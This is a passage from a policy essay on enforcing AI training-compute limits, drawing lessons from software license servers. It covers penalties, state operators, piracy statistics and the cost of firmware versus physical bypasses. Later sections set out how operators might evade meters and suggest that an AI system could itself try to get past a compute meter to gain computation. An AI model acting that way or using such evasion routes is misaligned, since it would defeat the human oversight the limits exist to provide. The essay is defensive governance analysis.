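If an operator gains only the $14 million of chip time in an illegal training run of 10^25 FLOP, and an issuer catches and collects from one violator in four, the fine would have to exceed $56 million to make the breach unprofitable. If the finished model were worth $500 million to the operator, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, which would not be enough in the second example.

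Raising the fine is one remedy, but raising it beyond the company's assets adds no deterrence. It may be better to take away what the company gained from the breach. The zPrime injunction did this, and section 1203 allows courts to order the destruction of a device involved in a violation. A compute law could require the operator to delete an illegally trained model. The US Federal Trade Commission has already required some companies to delete models built with improperly obtained data. But a model is a file, so the operator may have kept a copy.

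Several parties could impose penalties on an operator, with different effects:

| Penalty | Who imposes it | What limits its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Court or regulator | The operator's assets within reach |
| Deletion of the model | Court or regulator | Hidden copies |
| Prison for managers | Criminal court | Managers abroad; proof of intent |
| No further chips | Government and chip makers | Chips the operator already has; aliases and smuggling |
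| No repairs or updates | Chip maker | Chips that work well without them |
| No further compute licenses | Issuer | Stockpiles; chips with a broken check |

Refusing to supply an operator with more chips is a slow penalty. An operator with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, enough for about 125 training runs of 10^25 FLOP. It would fall behind competitors with newer chips, but it could break the limit many times before its existing chips wore out.

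Withholding compute licenses, as Offline Licensing would allow, is much faster and needs no court. But an operator that has already forged licenses or removed the license check on its chips doesn't need new ones. Withholding is therefore a good response to late reports or a refused inspection, but a poor one to tampering.

An issuer that cuts an operator off completely also loses the threat of doing so. Once MathWorks had ended the Harbin universities' access, it had little left to withhold from them. An issuer would do better to start with smaller steps, such as shorter licenses, more inspections or a reduced allowance, and keep a complete cutoff for serious breaches.

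### Operators with a state behind them

Most of these penalties depend on a government willing to enforce them. If the operator is a ministry or a military laboratory, the government would have to prosecute itself. Foreign courts could try to act, but states have broad immunity from lawsuits, and a state can absorb fines that would ruin a company. It can also refuse to admit inspectors or hand over the people responsible.

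Governments often exempt themselves in advance. Section 1201 doesn't prohibit authorized intelligence, investigative or information security work by US federal, state or local officials, or by people working under a government contract. A similar clause in a compute law would create a large gap, since an AI developer with a defense contract could claim that a training run was government work. Legislators could narrow the gap by requiring exempt work to use up a separate, counted allowance.

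A private company can have much of the same protection if its government wants it to succeed. Officials may decline to investigate, as Russian firms had reason to expect in 2022, or block a foreign audit. But Narwal, unlike a military university, sells to foreign consumers and may want to settle for that reason, whatever officials in China think of Cadence's claims.

The remaining pressure on a state comes from other states, which can refuse to sell it chips. This would hurt a country that can't make its own, but only if all the main suppliers take part and watch for intermediaries. A blacklist doesn't always stop sales, since the university that Cadence supplied was on one throughout the period of the 56 violations. A state that makes advanced chips could withstand a ban much longer, and could leave the check out of its own chips.

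## Judging how far the license record predicts AI compute enforcement

A state that makes its own chips is the hardest operator to hold to a compute limit, and hardly any customer of a software publisher resembles it. Lawsuits also give a poor picture of ordinary customers, because publishers don't sue firms that pay. Knowing how much use goes unpaid would help in judging what license servers predict for AI, but the published estimates mostly cover other kinds of software and come from organizations that benefit from high numbers.

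### How BSA estimates unlicensed use

The most widely quoted rates of unlicensed software use come from BSA, a trade association of software companies. BSA's *Software Management* (2018) estimates that 37 percent of software on personal computers worldwide was unlicensed in 2017, with a commercial value of $46.3 billion. In 2024, Revenera was still using this as BSA's latest survey.

| | 2011 | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 |
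|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 42% | 43% | 39% | 37% |
| United States | 19% | 18% | 17% | 15% |
| Germany | 26% | 24% | 22% | 20% |
| Russia | 63% | 62% | 64% | 62% |
| China | 77% | 74% | 70% | 66% |

Nobody counted unlicensed copies to get these rates. As BSA's *Methodology* explains, the research firm IDC estimates how many programs people installed in a year and subtracts the number they acquired legally:

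unlicensed rate = (programs installed − programs legally acquired) ÷ programs installed

IDC estimates the number of programs installed by multiplying the number of PCs that received software by the average number of programs on each, which it takes from surveys. It estimates the number of legal copies by dividing the value of the software market by an average price that accounts for free programs.

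Small errors in these inputs can change the result a lot. Suppose a million PCs each received 10 programs, and legal sales came to $320 million at an average price of $50. That makes 6.4 million legal copies out of 10 million, so the unlicensed rate is 36 percent. If the average price was $45, the rate falls to 29 percent. If the price was $50 but each PC received 11 programs, the rate rises to 42 percent.

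### Criticism of the estimates

The 2017 rates cover more than 110 economies, but IDC surveyed PC users in 32 countries and estimated the number of programs per PC for the rest. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in 2010 that experts had questioned this kind of estimate. They also objected to BSA's assumption that every unlicensed copy replaced a sale, which affects the estimate of lost revenue but not the unlicensed rate. BSA revised its method in 2011, so some of this criticism may not apply to the later figures.

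IDC could estimate a piracy rate without a fresh survey, even for a country with good market data. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2009) published IDC's defense of that year's figure for Canada. IDC said that the number of programs per PC was stable in countries with little piracy, and that it studied Canada regularly using confidential methods. Geist took this as an admission that the Canadian figure was a guess.

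BSA's trend over time also has problems. *On the Reliability of Software Piracy Statistics* examines national rates from 1997 to 2007, during which BSA replaced its consultant with IDC. Before the change, the average rate fell by 2.0 percentage points a year. It then jumped, and after that fell by only 1.1 points a year. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2007 average would have been about 45 percent instead of just over 55. IDC had also begun to count more kinds of software, so the older figures were not necessarily more accurate. The paper advises using BSA's statistics "with great caution".

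BSA's members gain when governments enforce software licenses more strictly, and BSA asks governments to do so in its 2018 survey. Piracy statistics have also been key evidence in an annual US review that can lead to trade sanctions against countries with weak intellectual property protection. BSA therefore had little reason to choose assumptions that would lower its estimates, though this doesn't make them wrong.

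The survey's scope matters more for compute limits than any bias in it. The survey covers PCs used at home and at work, including games and personal finance programs, and leaves out software that runs on servers and mainframes. Most PC programs never contact a license server, so the 37 percent rate is a poor guide to how often engineering firms bypass license servers.

### What software publishers report

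Revenera's surveys are more recent and include publishers of engineering software, but they measure opinions. Revenera (2025) surveyed 501 product leaders at technology companies and found that 31 percent considered piracy a major cause of lost revenue, and another 43 percent considered it at least a moderate one.

A year earlier, Revenera had asked 418 respondents how much revenue they were losing to three kinds of unlicensed use. Revenera defines piracy as use of software altered to remove or bypass the license check, overuse as use beyond the license's limits, and misuse as deliberately configuring the software to allow overuse, for example by cloning it. Nine percent of respondents said they lost more than 30 percent of annual revenue to piracy, 9 percent said the same of overuse, and 13 percent said the same of misuse.

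Many of these answers probably rest on weak evidence, because a publisher that doesn't look for unlicensed use can only guess how much it loses. When respondents explained how they learned about such use, 60 percent mentioned anecdotes from their sales and support staff, 54 percent audits and 43 percent whistleblowers. In the 2025 survey, only 31 percent used telemetry to look for it, according to Revenera's summary.

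Revenera also sells the telemetry that finds unlicensed users, and it says its data has helped customers collect more than $4.2 billion in license revenue since 2010. Revenera's *Software Piracy Statistics* estimates that publishers could collect another $18.7 billion in countries with strong intellectual property laws, $2.5 billion more than the year before. But the estimate uses BSA's values for 2017, which hadn't changed, so the increase probably reflects changes in which countries Revenera listed.

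That list ranks countries by the unlicensed use that Revenera's customers detect. The United States came third in 2024, although BSA gives it one of the lowest unlicensed rates in the world. A large country can have a lot of unlicensed use and still pay for most of its software. Germany rose from 11th to sixth in 2025, which Revenera attributes mainly to pirated computer-aided design and engineering simulation software. This is the best recent sign that the problem persists in the industries that use license servers, but it doesn't give a rate. There is no known reliable public estimate of the unlicensed share of license-server software.

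### Two readings of the record

License servers have arguably succeeded. Publishers have used them for nearly 40 years, and probably wouldn't have kept paying for license managers that brought in no money. Most customers in the countries where engineering software sells best seem to pay, even though they could find altered copies. A regulator might conclude that a compute limit doesn't need a perfect check, as long as compliance is easy and cheating carries some risk.

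This argument may overstate the license server's effect. Customers also pay because they want the program, its updates and technical support, because their contracts require it, and because their own clients may ask about licenses. The industry's survival shows that the whole arrangement is profitable, which it could be even if the check stopped only honest mistakes. A compute limit offers the operator no comparable benefits, and a developer that obeys one gives up a model it wants.

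The case for pessimism is that owners have often defeated the check when they wanted to. Customers at chip design firms used counterfeit keys, Neon moved mainframe work off IBM's meter, and miners got around all three versions of Nvidia's limiter within about 15 months of the first one's release. One simulation software publisher found that hardening its products didn't work and switched to identifying unlicensed users and billing them, according to a case study by the vendor Revenera, *Leading Global Simulation Software Provider achieves reduced piracy and $3M revenue growth*.

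Yet these cases are a biased sample. Someone who considers removing a license check and decides against it leaves no trace, so almost all the known cases are failures. They also involve only checks that publishers could afford to put in commercial products. None of those publishers sealed customers' computers inside tamper-responsive enclosures or had them inspected every month.

The optimist is mostly describing average customers, who pay for their licenses, while the pessimist is mostly describing the most determined customers, who bypass the license controls. How much the average customer's compliance should reassure a regulator depends on how many breaches an AI compute limit can tolerate and still be effective.

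### How many breaches a limit can survive

A software publisher can survive a lot of unlicensed use. If five of its 100 customers stop paying and the rest pay the same as before, it still collects 95 percent of its revenue. It may even sell to some of the five later. Revenera advises publishers to treat unlicensed users as sales leads, since they have already shown that they want the product. GAO noted that people who learn a program from a pirated copy may later buy it because switching to another is too much trouble.

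A cap on dangerous training has no such margin for error. Suppose ten operators are capable of an illegal run, and each has a 5 percent chance of completing one in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of a year without a breach is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. The chance of ten such years in a row is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. For a 90 percent chance of no breach in ten years, each operator's annual risk would have to be about 0.1 percent.

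These numbers are based on the assumption that a single breach defeats a limit's purpose, which is true of only some limits. If the aim is to slow a race among companies, an operator that secretly exceeds its allowance by 10 percent does limited harm, and a limit that everyone else obeys is still worth having. Dean and Larsen's plan for disclosing and reallocating compute could work despite errors of this kind. If the aim is to keep anyone from training a model that could escape control or help to build a biological weapon, a single breach may be enough to defeat it. The record of license servers is therefore encouraging for limits meant to slow a race, but discouraging for limits meant to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model.

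### Fewer operators and visible machines

A compute limit should be easier to enforce at AI data centers than a software license is at engineering firms. Thousands of customers use a popular license manager, and the publisher never visits most of them. Far fewer organizations can assemble tens of thousands of advanced chips, so a regulator could get to know each organization, inspect its buildings and interview its staff.

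A large training run also leaves physical signs, unlike a pirated program. A run of 10^26 FLOP that takes 90 days needs about 32,500 H100s, again at 40 percent utilization. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 23 megawatts. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centers by their heat, but that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other large jobs such as climate simulation. He found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm.

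Anyone can copy a program at no cost, but AI chips are scarce. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centers. License managers have never had comparable tracking, and a publisher can't count the computers that could run its software.

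### Where the comparison is too kind to a compute limit

Other differences favor the operator. The stakes are higher, which justifies spending more on attacks as well as defenses. A firm with one counterfeit license saves the price of a license, while a developer that breaks a compute limit might gain a model worth billions of dollars. The developer also already employs people who understand the chips and their software very well.

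Visible clusters may also become less necessary. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, according to research that Ansari cites. In one case the sites exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the largest models. An operator could also use them to spread a secret run over many small sites, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors may have to monitor places with as few as 5,000 chips.

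A compute limit also weakens over time, even if nobody breaks it. A license for 50 users still covers 50 users after ten years, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then after three years a limit of 10^26 FLOP would permit a model that once needed 8 × 10^26. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, or improve a finished model with further training that typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation. An issuer can't learn from license managers how fast to lower an allowance to keep up.

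The largest difference between enforcing software licenses and enforcing compute limits is state backing. Governments often enforce foreign software licenses. Revenera quotes two China-based specialists who put foreign software companies' success rate in Chinese courts at 85.3 percent, though it doesn't explain how they calculated it. Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence about compute limits, because a government loses almost nothing by letting a foreign publisher collect from a local manufacturer but could lose a great deal by giving up an AI model it considers vital to its security.

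Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of verification that might work against states determined to hide violations: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors for power and similar signals, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They judge that an operator could probably get around the methods that rely on chips and attached devices until research makes substantial progress. The methods that rely on people need much less preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear.

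### What it costs to copy a bypass

The software record is most useful for predicting what happens when someone can copy a bypass. An attacker who finds a flaw in the firmware of one H100 can use it on all 32,500 chips in the 90-day run. Installing the altered firmware would take little more work than an ordinary update.

A physical bypass must be repeated on every chip. If opening a chip's enclosure and disabling the check took two hours, 32,500 chips would take 65,000 hours, or about 33 working years of 2,000 hours each. The table compares this with a software bypass that takes an assumed ten working years to develop and no time to copy. The table leaves out the time needed to develop the physical bypass.

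| Chips freed | Work for the software bypass | Work for the physical bypass | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 hours | 2,000 hours | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 20,000 hours | 20,000 hours | 293 days |
| 32,500 | 20,000 hours | 65,000 hours | 90 days |
| 100,000 | 20,000 hours | 200,000 hours | 29 days |

Two hours of physical work per chip would not deter a company willing to pay for the run. A team of 130 technicians could finish all 65,000 hours in about three months. At an assumed $100 an hour, their labor would cost $6.5 million, less than 5 percent of the $140 million that the chip time would cost at $2 per chip-hour.

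The other drawbacks of physical work are more likely to deter an operator. If the technicians ruined one chip in 20, the operator would lose 1,625 chips, worth about $49 million at an assumed $30,000 each. The opened enclosures would be evidence for an inspector. And if each chip needed eight hours in a laboratory, the work would take 130 working years and a lot of specialized equipment.

Any of the 130 technicians could also report the scheme. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.98^130, or 93 percent. For three engineers who write a software bypass, it would be about 6 percent. Real employees are not independent, since an operator would choose people it trusts and could hide the purpose of the work from them. Baker and colleagues say more generally that whistleblower programs depend on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

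This advantage disappears if opening one chip reveals a secret that works on all of them. A shared signing key or firmware flaw found in a single day of laboratory work would give the operator a bypass it could copy to other chips. Chip makers would have to give each chip its own secrets and assume that an attacker will eventually learn everything about the design.

### AI could make attacks cheaper

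Finding the flaw behind a software bypass still takes time and skill, but AI models that can read and write code could do part of this work. If they cut the ten working years assumed in the table to one, a software bypass would take 2,000 hours. It would then need less work than a physical bypass for any operator with more than 1,000 chips, instead of 10,000.

An AI developer would be unusually well equipped to attack a compute limit, because it could use its own models to find flaws. Even if its public models refuse to help with hacking, it can run its own copies without that safeguard. The operators it is most important to restrain therefore have the best tools for defeating the limit. The customers who attacked license managers had no such advantage over the publishers.

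Chip makers can use the same models to find and fix flaws before shipping a chip. This should help most with small, simple components such as a guarantee processor, which a company could examine line by line. But a defender has to find nearly all the serious flaws, because an attacker needs only one. The design also has to resist attacks for years after the chip leaves the factory, while the attackers' models keep improving.

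AI helps much less with opening 32,500 enclosures than with attacking software. It could help plan the work, and robots might eventually speed it up, but the operator would still have to handle each chip. Easier software attacks are therefore another reason to put the check in hardware that an operator can't alter without touching it.

### When the workload attacks the limit

A design program doesn't try to evade its own license check, so if it gets past the check, a person has altered it. An AI system may try to get past a compute limit without anyone altering it.

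An AI system pursuing a goal could benefit from more computation, so it might try to get past a meter that limits it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists new threats from highly capable AI systems among the main difficulties of verification. No AI system has had the chance to attack an on-chip compute meter, because no working prototype exists yet.

A company could therefore break a compute limit without deciding to. The law would have to specify whether the operator is responsible, and the check would need protection from the code running on the chip as well as from the chip's owner. An honest operator would want that protection, and a developer worried about its own models might pay for a stronger meter. Software customers, by contrast, have never had much reason to help publishers strengthen license checks.

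### A cooperative company

A company that accepts the limit will probably stay within it even if the check is weak. Most of its violations will be mistakes, such as jobs the scheduler didn't count or chips someone left out of a report. It will complain about false stops and ask for longer grace periods, as license-server customers and Nvidia's vGPU customers had reason to do. For such a company, regular reports and the counters already on its chips may be enough.

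Tampering at companies that had seemed cooperative would refute this prediction. If inspectors examined ten such companies and found altered firmware or deliberately hidden jobs at two or more, regulators could no longer rely on cooperation and would need much stronger hardware everywhere.

### A company cutting corners

Judging from the zPrime case, a company that wants to exceed the limit without getting caught will start with work that the meter doesn't count. It will label training as inference, use exempt chips, split its runs and use every grace period in full. These choices are also easier to defend in court than altered firmware.

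If only software enforces the limit, somebody will probably find a bypass within about two years of the limit becoming expensive to obey, and some companies will use it. Few companies will open thousands of chips to defeat a check built into the hardware.

Either of two findings would refute this. The first is a software check that survives for five years while blocking training runs developers value and while outside researchers are free to attack it, which would be much better than license managers have done. The second is a company caught with thousands of physically altered chips, which would mean that the cost of copying a physical bypass deters companies less than it seems to.

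### A hostile state

A state determined to break the limit will probably succeed, and the check will do little to stop it. The state might use chips from its own factories, hide a flaw in chips it helps manufacture, or collect smuggled ones. Its own courts won't punish it, and it can choose technicians who are unlikely to talk. Other countries would most likely learn of the breach from intelligence, a defector or missing chips, and might learn too late. License managers have rarely faced an opponent like this, so their record supports this prediction less than it supports the ones about companies.

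The best evidence against it would be proof, perhaps from captured documents or a defector, that a state had spent several years and a large budget trying to defeat the check on thousands of chips, then given up. Years without a detected breach would be much weaker evidence, because a state that had succeeded would try to hide it.
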